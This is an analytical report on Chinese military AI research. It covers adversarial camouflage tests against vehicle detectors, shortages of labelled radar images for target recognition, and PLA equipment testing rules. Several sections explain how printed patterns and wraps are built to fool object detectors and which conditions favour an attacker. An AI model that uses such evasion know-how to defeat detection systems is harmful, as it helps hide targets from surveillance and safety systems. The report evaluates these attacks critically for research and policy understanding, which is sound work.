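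A vehicle that software mistakes for a person might escape a drone hunting for armour, but not one that attacks soldiers. The paper itself refers to road safety, and says that a self-driving car is in more danger if it mistakes an object for a person or a stop sign than for a cake.

### A real car in Xi'an

Tests on toys and printed models don't show how camouflage performs on full-size vehicles. In March 2026, Di, Cai and colleagues published *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It describes what they believe is the first attempt to measure the effect of full-coverage camouflage on a real vehicle.

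All five authors work at the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology. The institute is reportedly linked to the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering, but the preprint does not mention the university, and the institute's military affiliation is unconfirmed. There is weaker evidence of a military connection in an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Vehicle robust adversarial texture generation based on data augmentation* (Cai, Di and colleagues, 2025). The journal's notes list 光电防护 (protection against optical and electronic sensors) among an author's research interests.

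The pattern also comes from that earlier paper. Cai and colleagues had varied the brightness and contrast of the training images and added noise to the texture after each round, to prepare it for real conditions. But they had optimised it for a different car, so for the new test the team matched the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two cars, rescaled each part separately and blended the seams. They had previously printed the design for a 1:24 scale model, so they enlarged it with software that fills in missing detail. They then printed it on matt plastic film, to avoid glare, and wrapped a Peugeot 307 saloon in it.

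The team parked the car facing north, south, east and west in turn, and photographed it while walking around it at two distances and from a roof about two storeys up. They took 394 pictures, first of the plain car and then, about a week later, of the wrapped one. They then ran six object detectors on the pictures to see whether they would detect the car. All six were trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and the team did not adapt them to the task.

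The table shows the percentage of cars each detector missed, first without the pattern and then with it. The team reports simulation and scale-model results for only three of the detectors.

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78 → 59.50 | 31.56 → 19.84 | 3.87 → 17.00 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20 → 63.20 | 39.66 → 47.29 | 4.66 → 10.50 |
| YOLO11 | – | – | 4.39 → 7.35 |
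| RT-DETR | 13.09 → 63.27 | 32.78 → 62.78 | 0.00 → 2.50 |
| SSD | – | – | 14.10 → 12.70 |
| Faster R-CNN | – | – | 13.60 → 10.40 |

The worst-affected detector still found the real wrapped Peugeot 83% of the time. Di and colleagues write that the attack on YOLOv5 was about 60% weaker in reality than in simulation, and this was the smallest drop for any detector. The increase in missed cars was 83% smaller than in simulation for YOLOv8 and 95% smaller for RT-DETR. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed fewer wrapped cars than plain ones, which Di and colleagues attribute partly to the week between the two sets of photographs.

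The smaller differences may be due to chance. If half the pictures show the wrapped car, the increase for YOLO11 is about six photographs. The increase for YOLOv5 is about 26, which is less likely to be due to chance.

In the scale-model column, YOLOv5 missed fewer cars with the pattern than without it, but its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, fell from 97.40% to 45.13%. Many of its detections were of things that were not there or had boxes in the wrong place. The authors describe the scale-model results as falling between those from simulation and reality, which is true of YOLOv8 but not of YOLOv5's rate of missed cars.

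### Why the effect shrank

Di and colleagues blame the combined effect of several problems. Fitting the pattern to a different car stretched and cropped it, and enlarging it blurred the detail. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and sunlight and reflections change the colours further. The windows, wheels and headlights stayed uncovered, and detectors sometimes recognised the car from those alone. Li and colleagues had already pointed out that many earlier methods don't produce a flat pattern that can be printed. People have to cut the pattern out of pictures taken from fixed angles, and it no longer fits properly where the bodywork curves.

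The detectors had also improved. The team had optimised the pattern against YOLOv3, and each newer version of YOLO in the test resisted it better. RT-DETR, which has a different design, may rely more on an object's overall shape than on its surface. The team suggests that training on hundreds of thousands of varied examples makes detectors harder to fool in general.

Part of the gap may come from the simulation. YOLOv5 missed nearly 29% of the simulated cars even without the pattern, but it missed the plain Peugeot in less than 4% of the photographs. A detector that already misses many cars is easier to fool, so the simulation probably overstated the pattern's effect.

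In another 200 photographs, taken between late afternoon and twilight, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6% of the time. The authors conclude that in poor light the camera loses the fine detail of the pattern and the detector relies on the car's outline instead. Simulation was misleading here, because most attacks in the virtual city of Duan and colleagues had worked better in the dark. However, the evening test has no pictures of the plain car for comparison. Faster R-CNN missed only 0.5% of wrapped cars in the evening but 13.6% of plain cars by day, which suggests that something other than the pattern differed between the sessions.

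The most promising result for an attacker came from pictures of the car taken by a small drone. From directly above, a camera sees mostly the roof, which the pattern covers completely, and hardly any of the wheels. In the paper's examples, different detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle and a mobile phone. However, there were only 26 such pictures, and the paper gives no error rates or comparison with the plain car. Detectors trained mainly on everyday photographs may have trouble with any car seen from above, with or without the pattern.

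### Chen's case for risk and opportunity

Yuwei Chen of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, a research body within the state aircraft industry, had argued in 2022 that such patterns could decide battles. In Chen, *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, the argument starts from the kill chain, here divided into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The time from first search to final assessment is the sum of the six:

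*T*(total) = *T*(find) + *T*(fix) + *T*(track) + *T*(target) + *T*(engage) + *T*(assess)

Armies adopt AI to shorten these times, and the more they rely on it, the more they lose when it fails. Sensors pick up a pattern on a target in the first steps, and the resulting error carries into later ones. If the software never identifies the target, the fix step never ends and the attack never happens. Chen writes that AI would "instantly become the most unreliable link". An army could do this to an enemy, but the enemy could do it first. Chen expects this danger to slow the military use of AI until the software is stable enough, and says the two main research tasks are protecting one's own AI and undermining the enemy's.

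To illustrate the argument, Chen used *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial war game. Blue sends a reconnaissance drone to find Red's airfield and sends F-35 fighters to bomb it. Both sides fly American aircraft, so it isn't clear which, if either, stands for China. In the first game, Blue finds the airfield in one second and destroys it in about six minutes without losing an aircraft. In the second, Red has put adversarial patterns on the airfield, and Blue needs 358 seconds to detect it. The drone has to fly within about three nautical miles of the airfield, where Red shoots it down. Blue loses four aircraft and gives up after about 31 minutes.

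Chen assumed the effect that the game seems to demonstrate. To represent the patterns, Chen took a number that set how easily Blue could identify the target and lowered it from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. The result shows that a force which can't identify its target may lose, whether because of camouflage, smoke or bad weather, but not that a painted pattern could reduce identification by that much. Chen also reports only one outcome for each case, although a random setting requires many runs. Blue's commander made things easier for Red by sending the same drone closer and closer. A real commander might have used radar or an old satellite photograph, which would still show where the airfield was.

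Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), engineers at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, a missile and rocket developer, make the case for attack more directly. In *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method*, they call research on deceiving intelligent reconnaissance urgent. Their patches make a classifier misidentify a target as a type the attacker has chosen. Their stated aim is camouflage, with no reference to self-driving cars.

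### RAND's test with a Jeep

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, American researchers at RAND, reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether an enemy could use adversarial attacks to hide a valuable target from the US military. They put printed patches on a Jeep Wrangler and drove it through bushes and open desert while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They made the test easy for the attacker by designing the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors.

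When the researchers added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. In the desert, the patches sometimes made the detectors mark the Jeep's edges incorrectly, but they stopped working once the drone rose above about 100 feet, because a camera captures less detail from farther away. If a four-metre car spans 400 pixels, each pixel covers one centimetre. At ten times the distance, the car spans 40 pixels and each covers ten centimetres, so any finer detail in the pattern blurs away. Surveillance aircraft fly much higher and may view a target from many kilometres to the side. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would then have to be at least the size of a football field, too large for anything that moves.

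Video makes hiding even harder. At 30 frames a second, a pattern that fools the detector in 99% of frames fails once every 3.3 seconds on average, which may be enough to follow a vehicle. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, a pattern that works from one angle will probably also work in the next frame, so the failures may come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

RAND's other main finding was that simpler tricks are often cheaper and more effective. The clearest measurements come from audio tests. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced the accuracy of speaker-identification software from 82% to 70%, while adding ordinary static reduced it to 56% and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The researchers did not compare their patches with nets or ordinary camouflage paint, so for vehicles the finding rests on reasoning. The reasoning is good,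 because a net can hide a vehicle from people as well as from software, and its user does not need to know which detector the enemy has.

They also limited their study to flat patches and to hiding, leaving out decoys like the dummy guns at Zhurihe. Adversarial patterns suit decoys better than hiding in one respect, because a few false detections can waste an enemy's time even if most of the decoys fail. The researchers recommended combining cameras with radar and intercepted signals, but warned that the combination has to be well designed. A self-driving Uber car involved in a fatal accident in 2018 had several kinds of sensor and still failed to classify a pedestrian correctly in time.

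### What the Peugeot adds to the argument

The Peugeot test supports RAND's finding that camouflage loses effectiveness between simulation and reality. Di and colleagues used the format that was supposed to solve the problem with RAND's flat patches, on a car a few steps from the camera, and most of the effect still disappeared. If Chen's war game had used their figures, the drone's software would have found the target in at least 83% of pictures. It would have missed the target in three independent pictures at most about 0.5% of the time (0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17).

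The Xi'an team's work weakens RAND's position on one practical point. Zhang and colleagues had ruled out putting adversarial patterns on the roof or in the camouflage paint of a moving vehicle, but the Xi'an team made and fitted a whole-car wrap in about a week. An army could do the same to a truck, provided the pattern worked. The drone pictures also suggest that RAND's attackers might have gained more by covering every surface, at least at low altitude. The preprint doesn't give the drone's height, so it is unclear whether a full wrap would still work above 100 feet, where RAND's patches failed.

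*Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025), a study listed by the Harbin Institute of Technology, reports a more encouraging result for an attacker, with a success rate of 84.5% over time against detection from drones. The researchers trained their pattern for overhead images, whereas the Xi'an team reused one from another car. The disappointing result in Xi'an may therefore be partly due to the reused pattern rather than a limit of the technique, and a second attempt designed for the Peugeot and for newer detectors would probably do better.

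None of these experiments used a military detector. An army would train its software on military vehicles, including camouflaged ones, and could retrain it after noticing a new pattern. Patterns the enemy has never seen would therefore work better, so an army would save them for the start of a war instead of publishing them.

As in the radar research, the motives are mixed. Di and colleagues present their work as a contribution to safer robots and vehicles, and their mostly negative result helps readers judge how serious the threat is. But neither they nor the two PLA-linked teams of 2022 tested a way to make detectors more resistant. All three studies measured how well a vehicle could escape detection, and the AMS team stated that aim openly.

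The Xi'an team also did not compare the adversarial wrap with a random pattern, ordinary military camouflage or a net, which is the comparison a commander would want most. They photographed the Peugeot only in its normal paint and in the wrap. In the simulation by Cai and colleagues, random noise on the car lowered the average precision of five detectors from 72.5% to 61.2%. Some of the modest effect on the real car could therefore come from its odd appearance alone, and plain green paint might have worked as well.

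## Scarce labelled data and simulated training data

The detectors in the camouflage tests learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled photographs, but radar researchers have no comparable dataset. *SARATR-X* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.4 million photographs, with MSTAR, from which most researchers use only a few thousand radar images. Most of the team works at NUDT, which has tried to get round the shortage by collecting new images, simulating others and designing networks that need fewer labels.

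### Why labelled radar images are scarce

Labelling a radar image takes an expert, whereas almost anyone can label a photograph of a lorry. Li and colleagues write that there are too few experts to label the radar images that already exist. The public datasets behind EarthGPT, a model that handles several types of aerial and satellite image, contain 907,945 optical images but only 10,554 synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, all of ships.

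*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review from NUDT, stresses that a radar recogniser also needs more images of each vehicle because the bright points shift with the viewing angle. An army that wanted one image for every five degrees around a vehicle, from four heights and on five kinds of ground, would need 72 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 images of that vehicle for a single radar, and more if crews added armour or turned the turret.

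Labelled images of enemy tanks are hard to collect because an enemy will not let a foreign aircraft circle its tanks and photograph them. Satellites can photograph the tanks, but someone then has to identify them. Ships are easier to label because most of them broadcast their identity and position, which researchers can match to satellite images. The labels still contain errors, and a warship can stop broadcasting. Even so, the images that Li and colleagues gathered from public sources include 73,973 ships and only 46,096 vehicles.

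Li and colleagues blame "data sensitivity" for the lack of shared data and code. Zhou and colleagues found that remote sensing researchers publish about as many papers a year as computer vision researchers, but only about a quarter as many public code repositories. That count includes civilian work, so habit rather than secrecy may explain part of the difference.

### Scoring well on MSTAR without the vehicle

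Chinese researchers have relied heavily on the MSTAR dataset, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA produced in the 1990s. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies of radar target recognition still use it. Zhou and colleagues list ten openly available datasets for classifying targets in radar images. Five are Chinese, but four of those cover ships or aircraft. Until NUDT released its own, every vehicle dataset on the list came from the United States or Denmark.

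The standard MSTAR test is easy. Networks are trained on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, meaning that the radar points 17 degrees below the horizontal, and tested on images taken at 15 degrees. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the two sets also show the vehicles from almost identical directions around them. Most test images therefore closely resemble a training image, and modern networks score about 99%.

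A network can often identify the vehicle in a SAR image even after the vehicle has been removed. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author study from Arizona, blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The likely reason is the shared background that Lemeire and colleagues noted in MSTAR, which *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) also describes.

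Shaya's result shows that a network can score well from the background alone, but not that ordinary networks depend on it. A network given only the vehicle scored 98.5%. Earlier work by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, comes closer to showing dependence. When they removed the ground from the test images, the accuracy of a network trained on complete images fell from 98% to 33%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the altered images looked unlike the training images.

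Radar specialists have known about the problem since 2004, when German researchers warned against drawing conclusions about real operations from MSTAR scores. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), several of the NUDT researchers behind SARATR-X found that networks varied in how much they relied on the background. They also found that this normally goes unnoticed on MSTAR because the same ground appears in the training and test data. They left open whether deep learning can recognise radar targets robustly at all.

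### NUDT's replacement

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR, also called NUDT4MSTAR, to replace MSTAR. The work ran from April 2023 to October 2024. They commissioned a Beijing company, whose name they translate as the Institute of Stealthy Engineering Technology, to collect and label the images. The team had to hire vehicles and sites and apply to use airspace.

A drone carried the radar at 10 metres a second and at heights of 120 to 400 metres, mostly at night. It flew in regular polygons around each scene to view the vehicles from many directions, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The scenes were a city, a factory, woodland, bare soil and an area the researchers call sandstone. The radar used two frequency bands and four polarizations, which are combinations of the orientations of the waves it sends and receives. Because the team had placed the vehicles, the labellers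 could check each image against deployment records and ordinary photographs. The labelling still took 14 people and two inspectors about four months.

ATRNet-STAR covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to lorries. Liu and colleagues give its size as 194,324 images and call it ten times as large as any earlier vehicle dataset. Shaya objects that this total counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems. The figures from Liu and colleagues support this objection, since the total is the sum of 97,375 images in ground range, which is laid out like a map, and 96,949 in slant range, which is laid out by distance from the radar. Without the double counting, ATRNet-STAR is about 6.7 times the size of MSTAR, which has 14,557 images. Only 24,361 of the ground-range images use any one polarization, so the number of separate looks at a vehicle is probably closer to 24,000.

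The dataset's variety is more useful than its size because researchers can change one condition at a time and see its effect. Liu and colleagues tested ten classification networks. The table shows the percentage of images that the best network and SARATR-X, NUDT's own model, identified correctly. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

| What changed between training and test | Best network | SARATR-X |
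|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Frequency band | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Polarization | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Depression angle, from 15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60 | 43.1 | 39.9 |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6 | 19.5 |
| Direction, from one sixth of the circle to the rest | 29.0 | 26.4 |

The 96.4% score overstates performance, because a random split puts very similar images of the same vehicle in both the training and test sets. The low scores matter more, because the enemy decides where to park its vehicles and an aircraft under fire can't choose its viewing angle. In woodland, SARATR-X identified only 2.7% of the vehicles. HDANet did best on new scenes, probably because it had also learned to separate the vehicle from its surroundings.

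The smaller training set, with 19,584 images instead of 68,091, could explain part of the drop on new scenes, but Shaya's experiments suggest that it is not the main cause. He trained a network on nine-tenths of the same 19,584 images. It identified 96.8% of the vehicles in the remaining tenth but only 22.8% in new scenes. When he blacked out everything except a square around the vehicle, accuracy on new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had caused some of the errors, so NUDT's dataset has MSTAR's flaw in a milder form. On the random split, a network given only the background identified 63.3% of the vehicles.

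One of the official tests mixes the 40 civilian vehicles with the ten from MSTAR, nine of which are Soviet-designed military types. The best network, SARATR-X, got 85.2% right, but the score doesn't show how often a network mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one. The images of the two groups also came from different radars, decades and places, so a network could tell the groups apart by the look of the image.

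Other researchers have begun to adopt the dataset. *SAR-GTR* (2025) uses it on the grounds that MSTAR, the American set of radar images that Chinese researchers worked with for decades, has become too small and too easy. An American researcher has found flaws in the Chinese dataset, which is free to download.

### Learning from unlabelled images

Collecting new images is expensive, but many unlabelled ones already exist. Li and colleagues designed SARATR-X, a foundation model, to learn from them. A foundation model learns general features from a large collection of data and then needs only a little training for each new task. The collection used for SARATR-X, SARDet-180K, has 186,600 images from 14 open datasets, some of them simulated.

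During this first stage, called pretraining, the program hides parts of each image, and the network has to predict the missing parts from the rest. No one has to tell it what the image shows. Speckle causes difficulty, because it is largely random and a network that tries to predict every pixel will spend much of its effort on noise. SARATR-X therefore predicts edges. The usual way to find an edge is to subtract the average brightness on one side of a point from the average on the other. Speckle multiplies the brightness, however, so bright metal produces large differences where there is no edge. Li and colleagues divide the two averages instead and take the logarithm:

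*G* = log(*M*₁ / *M*₂)

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages on the two sides. If speckle turns equal averages into 200 and 180 in a bright area, their difference is 20. In a dark area, the same relative change produces 20 and 18, which differ by only 2. The ratio is 1.11 in both cases, so bright areas no longer dominate. The program calculates *G* horizontally and vertically at three scales to suit targets of different sizes.

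To test the pretrained network, the team froze it and trained only a small final layer on a few labelled images from 25 classes of vehicles, ships and aircraft. The next table shows the average accuracy for different kinds of pretraining, all with the same network design.

| Pretraining | 5 labels per class | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 49.0 | 55.8 | 63.3 |
| Unlabelled photographs | 53.0 | 60.3 | 69.3 |
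| Unlabelled radar images, predicting pixels | 64.9 | 72.7 | 79.9 |
| Photographs, then radar images, predicting pixels | 71.5 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| Photographs, then radar images, predicting edges (SARATR-X) | 76.5 | 80.8 | 85.1 |

SARATR-X did better with five labels per class than every alternative except its closest competitor did with ten. Predicting edges helped most when labels were scarcest. However, MSTAR was one of the 14 datasets used for pretraining and also supplied some of the 25 classes, so the network had probably already been trained on unlabelled images of those vehicles. An analyst trying to identify a new foreign vehicle would not have that advantage.

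Pretraining on radar images may also have made the network rely more on the background. When Shaya repeated his background test with SARATR-X, it named the missing vehicle more often than a network pretrained on photographs did (79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR, and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR). The two scored almost the same on complete images, so an ordinary test would not reveal the difference. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden patches during pretraining teaches a network a great deal about terrain, but he did not test this explanation.

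Pretraining is one of several ways to learn from few examples. Meta-learning trains a network on many small recognition tasks, each with a few labelled images, so that it can learn new classes quickly. Liu and colleagues tried transfer learning, which some experts in Bresnick's survey recommended. They trained networks on their images of civilian vehicles, then gave them five images of each class in another dataset. This helped with other vehicles and with aircraft but made little difference for ships at sea. They also found that accuracy fell by about the same number of points each time the training set shrank by the same proportion, so the first few hundred images raise accuracy most and later gains require ever larger collections.

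### Simulated and generated images

A simulator starts from a three-dimensional model of a vehicle and calculates how radar waves would bounce off it. It can produce an image from any angle, already correctly labelled. Zhou and colleagues list three simulated datasets as openly available, two American and one Danish. Chinese teams also simulate data, but usually for a particular study.

The best-known of the three is SAMPLE, the American dataset that NUDT used to test attacks built from simulated data. Half of its ten vehicles are American, including the M1 and M60 tanks, so it is closer than MSTAR to what the PLA might face. It is also an unusually easy test of simulation. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that SAMPLE's makers used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to match the simulated images to the measured ones. In a war, the vehicles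 could differ considerably from the models used to simulate them. SAMPLE also covers only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle.

The simulated images still differ visibly from the real ones. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) explains that the simulator treated the ground as a uniform rough surface, which changed the speckle and the brightness of the background. A network can learn features that exist only in this artificial ground. Peng and colleagues add that limits in the wave calculations and differences in image processing contribute to the mismatch.

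An easier way to get more data is to alter real images by rotating, flipping or cropping them. This works well for photographs, but *A Task-Driven and Quality-Assured Agent Framework for SAR Data Generation* (2026) warns that it can produce impossible radar images. A radar shadow always points away from the radar. If a program rotates an image of a vehicle by 90 degrees, the shadow implies that the radar was in a different place, but the bright points on the vehicle are still those visible from the radar's original position.

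Generative networks produce new images that resemble their training data, which limits their usefulness when real images are scarce. One generator examined in *X-Fake* (2024) was trained on 237 MSTAR images, all taken at the same depression angle. It could not have learned from them how a tank looks from a much steeper angle or in a city street, and it may also have reproduced the telltale backgrounds.

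Two studies try to supply the missing information from a three-dimensional model. Both use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. *PriSAR* (2026) places its method between strict physical simulation and learning from data alone. *GeoDiff-SAR II* (2026) lets the user choose the direction, depression angle and polarization of the image. In tests on one simulated and one real dataset, its images improved recognition more than those from other generators. This does not show that they are as good as real images, and the method still needs an accurate model of the enemy's vehicle.

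### Adding simulated data to 30 real images

The gap between simulation and reality is large when a network has no real images to train on. The original substitute networks in the NUDT attack study recognised at most two thirds of SAMPLE's real images. In *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the case where engineers have a few real images as well as simulated ones. Four of the six researchers work at NUDT and two at Wuhan University.

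The team chose three MSTAR vehicles, the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the BTR-70 personnel carrier, and randomly picked ten real images of each. The simulated data came from a method developed in Wuhan. It divides a computer model of the vehicle into parts, traces radar rays as they bounce off and between them, and keeps the strongest sources of echoes. Instead of a picture, it produces a list of scattering centres, the simple shapes that NUDT had earlier used to fool recognisers. The list contains no grass or speckle, so a network can't learn the wrong background from it. The team had 360 lists for each vehicle and tested the network on 587 real images.

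| Training data | Correctly identified (%) |
|---|---|
| 30 real images | 77.78 |
| 30 real images and 1,080 simulated lists, simply combined | 75.64 |
| The same data with the team's adaptation method | 85.69 |

Adding 36 times as much simulated data made the network slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues take this as proof of a gap between simulated and real data. The drop was only about 13 of the 587 test images, so a different choice of real images might have reversed it. A safer conclusion is that the simulated data did not help until the team adapted it.

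The adaptation has three parts. The first is a filter that discards information unrelated to the type of vehicle. If *X* is the input, *Y* the vehicle's name and *Z* the features the network keeps, the aim is to:

maximise *I*(*Z*, *Y*) − *β* × *I*(*X*, *Z*)

The function *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards features that help identify the vehicle, the second penalises the network for retaining other information about the input, and *β* sets the balance between them. Another part of the method pulls simulated and real examples of the same vehicle together and pushes different vehicles apart. The last part uses the simulated data to teach the network which vehicles resemble each other. Used alone, the three parts raised accuracy to 82.62%, 81.37% and 80.41% respectively.

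With the best settings tried, the combined gain over real images alone was about eight percentage points, or some 46 test images. Accuracy stayed above 80% over a wide range of other settings. Real data still helped far more. With the largest real training set in the comparison, AConvNet, an ordinary radar network, identified every test image correctly without any simulated data. The test also used MSTAR, so the models may have identified some targets from the backgrounds of the real images.

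### Does the PLA itself lack data?

These studies show that data are scarce in public research. Liu and colleagues had to hire civilian vehicles, which suggests that a laboratory at the PLA's main engineering university had no large collection it could publish, though the PLA may still have an unpublished one. Images of Chinese tanks from a military radar would probably be secret, so cars and lorries were a sensible choice for a dataset meant for researchers everywhere.

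Besides the open datasets, Chinese researchers appear to have collections, possibly small, that outsiders can't download. Liu and colleagues mention NUAA-miniSAR, which contains radar images of eight military vehicles and an aircraft in a national defence park, but they do not mark it as open. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on real radar images of three types of aircraft, which they label only A, B and C.

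The PLA can image its own equipment during any exercise. Its satellites can also photograph foreign bases repeatedly, which would give it many images but few certain labels. The kind of pretraining used for SARATR-X would suit such an archive. Detailed images of American or Taiwanese vehicles from low-flying aircraft must be much harder to obtain, so the PLA's collection is probably uneven, even if it is large.

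Uneven training data can lead a network to mistake poorly covered vehicles for well-covered ones. Shaya trained networks on all 40 ATRNet-STAR vehicles at a depression angle of 15 degrees but on only 30 of them at 60 degrees, then tested the networks at 60 degrees. They correctly identified the other ten vehicles just 9.0% of the time, and in 89.5% of cases labelled them as one of the 30. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when no vehicle had training images at 60 degrees, so adding images of only some vehicles had made the networks worse at recognising the rest. A PLA recogniser trained on many images of Chinese vehicles from every angle and few of foreign ones might make the same mistake and report an enemy launcher as a friendly lorry. Because the radar's angle is known, Shaya proposes that the software pass an image to an analyst whenever a candidate vehicle has no training images from a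 similar angle.

The radar papers can't show how often the PLA faces such gaps. Complaints in Chinese journals about paper records and missing combat data are more direct evidence of a shortage inside the armed forces. PLA tenders for data services may be better evidence still, because a unit rarely pays for data it already has.

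## Testing, verification and explainability work

A recognition system trained on incomplete data can score well in a laboratory and still fail on the battlefield. The PLA decides whether such a system is ready for units through test and evaluation (试验鉴定), a sequence of trials and reviews that it uses for military equipment in general. This process works best for products that stay the same after they pass, but software that learns may keep changing.

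### Five steps to approval

Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, signed the order for the current rules, the 军队装备试验鉴定规定, which took effect on 10 February 2022. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022) translates 试验鉴定 as "experiment and assessment", but English readers may know the rules by other names. Xinhua's longer Chinese report, which Northwestern Polytechnical University reprinted in reading material for its party branches, calls the 56 articles the basic regulation for this work. The report lists five steps over the life of a piece of equipment but does not define them. The explanations in the table come from Chinese writing about tests or from the plain meaning of each term, and the drone is an illustration.

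| Step | What happens | A drone that recognises targets |
|---|---|---|
| Performance test (性能试验) | Engineers measure the equipment against its technical requirements | They count how many vehicles it identifies from a set height |
| Status appraisal (状态鉴定) | Officials decide whether the design meets those requirements | They approve one version of the aircraft and its software |
| Operational test (作战试验) | Testers try the equipment in conditions close to combat | The drone looks for hidden vehicles while an opponent jams it |
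| Approval for service (列装定型) | The PLA decides whether to field the equipment | Units begin to receive the drone |
| In-service assessment (在役考核) | The PLA checks how the equipment performs in use | Crews report what the drone misidentified |

Grevatt (2022), in *China introduces equipment testing guidelines*, apparently translates the fourth step as "installation assessments". This obscures the step's importance, because the PLA can still refuse a weapon at that point.

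The operational test matters most for AI that an enemy will try to deceive. Wang Zhi (2019), of the PLA's Unit 91776, defines it in *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示* as a test of whether equipment can carry out its missions against opposition in a near-real battlefield environment. He was writing about jammers and other electronic warfare equipment, which he argues nobody can judge outside a realistic contest. The same reasoning applies to a target recogniser, so its operational test should include people who are free to use nets, decoys and reflectors against it.

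Operational testing is fairly new in parts of the Chinese military. An article on American space equipment, *美军航天装备作战试验鉴定策略研究及案例分析* (2020), calls it a new and extremely difficult requirement for space equipment.

Grevatt quotes the regulation as "fully focused on preparing for wars". Xinhua's Chinese summary likewise stresses combat and the needs of troops and does not mention accidents or harm to civilians. Realistic tests could reveal both dangers, but their stated purpose is to find out whether the equipment will work in war.

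### Who does the testing

The Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department is central to the system. In an interview published by the military news site 81.cn (2019), Wang Changqin said that military reforms had created the department to bring equipment work under more unified leadership. He also mentioned a rule that holds people accountable for life for the quality of equipment. Military representatives inspect and accept the finished products. One of the department's bureaus proposed the current standard for their work, *装备检验验收要求* (GJB 3677B-2023), and a group of representatives in the Chongqing area drafted it.

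Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, told the South China Morning Post that the main purpose of the 2022 regulation was to give the PLA, as the consumer of the weapons, the final decision. But that decision depends on evidence, much of which comes from the developers.

In *Evolution and Enlightenment of the U.S. Military Equipment T&E Theory*, Yang, He and colleagues describe how this worked in late 2022, some ten months after the regulation took effect. They work at the Xi'an institute whose researchers later wrapped a Peugeot in adversarial camouflage. They say research or industrial departments generally run the performance tests and check most requirements in laboratories, so some faults appear only in the operational test, where they delay approval. Developers and producers are also "important participants" in the operational tests, which Yang, He and colleagues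 want to make more independent.

They give no example of a developer influencing a result, but it could happen with a target recogniser. The developer knows which images the network was trained on and can suggest a test site with similar ground and vehicles. The recogniser would then pass because the site resembles its training images, which is also why networks score well on MSTAR, and the military representatives would have no obvious way to notice.

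### What the public rules contain on AI

Xinhua's Chinese summary of the 2022 regulation refers to AI only once, and indirectly. It says that the PLA improved how it works in response to the trend towards informationized and intelligentized equipment, and that the new system should be flexible and efficient. The summary mentions no special test for software that learns. A second regulation, on equipment research, came into force in March 2025. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) reports that it has 49 articles on matters such as quality control, cost and acceptance, and that it calls for high quality, efficiency and low costs. These aims may be hard to reconcile when good tests are expensive.

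The acceptance standard, GJB 3677B, applies to ordered and repaired equipment of all kinds. It cites seven other military standards and one regulation, on subjects such as batch control, inspection and contract supervision. None of their titles mentions software or AI. One of these documents is a guide to statistical methods for quality management. Such methods help with shells, because shells in a batch differ slightly and a sample gives an idea of the whole batch. Copies of a trained network are identical and only the situations they face vary, so an inspector learns no more from checking a hundred copies than from checking one.

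Software has its own standard, GJB 5000B, a "maturity model" that rates how well developers of military software organise their work. Chen Yiling, Chen Qin and colleagues (2025) discuss it in *智能化武器系统中软件保障发展趋势探究*, an article in the journal of the PLA's Information Engineering University. They write that thousands of defence companies have been certified and that this has cut defects in military software by 20%, but they cite no source for the figure. Because the standard rates the development process rather than the finished software, a company could document every stage of a recogniser's training and still deliver one that mistakes lorries for missile launchers.

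These documents treat AI as another kind of equipment or software. The PLA may also have unpublished standards written specifically for AI.

Chen Yiling and colleagues say that the PLA lacks standards and manuals for 软件保障. The definition they quote, from a military standard on software development, covers the activities that keep software running as required after installation. This is closer to "software support" than to "software assurance" (proof that software is fit for use), although readers could easily take the term to mean the latter. Their complaint is therefore mainly about maintenance, but it still matters for testing because AI needs more changes after delivery than most equipment does.

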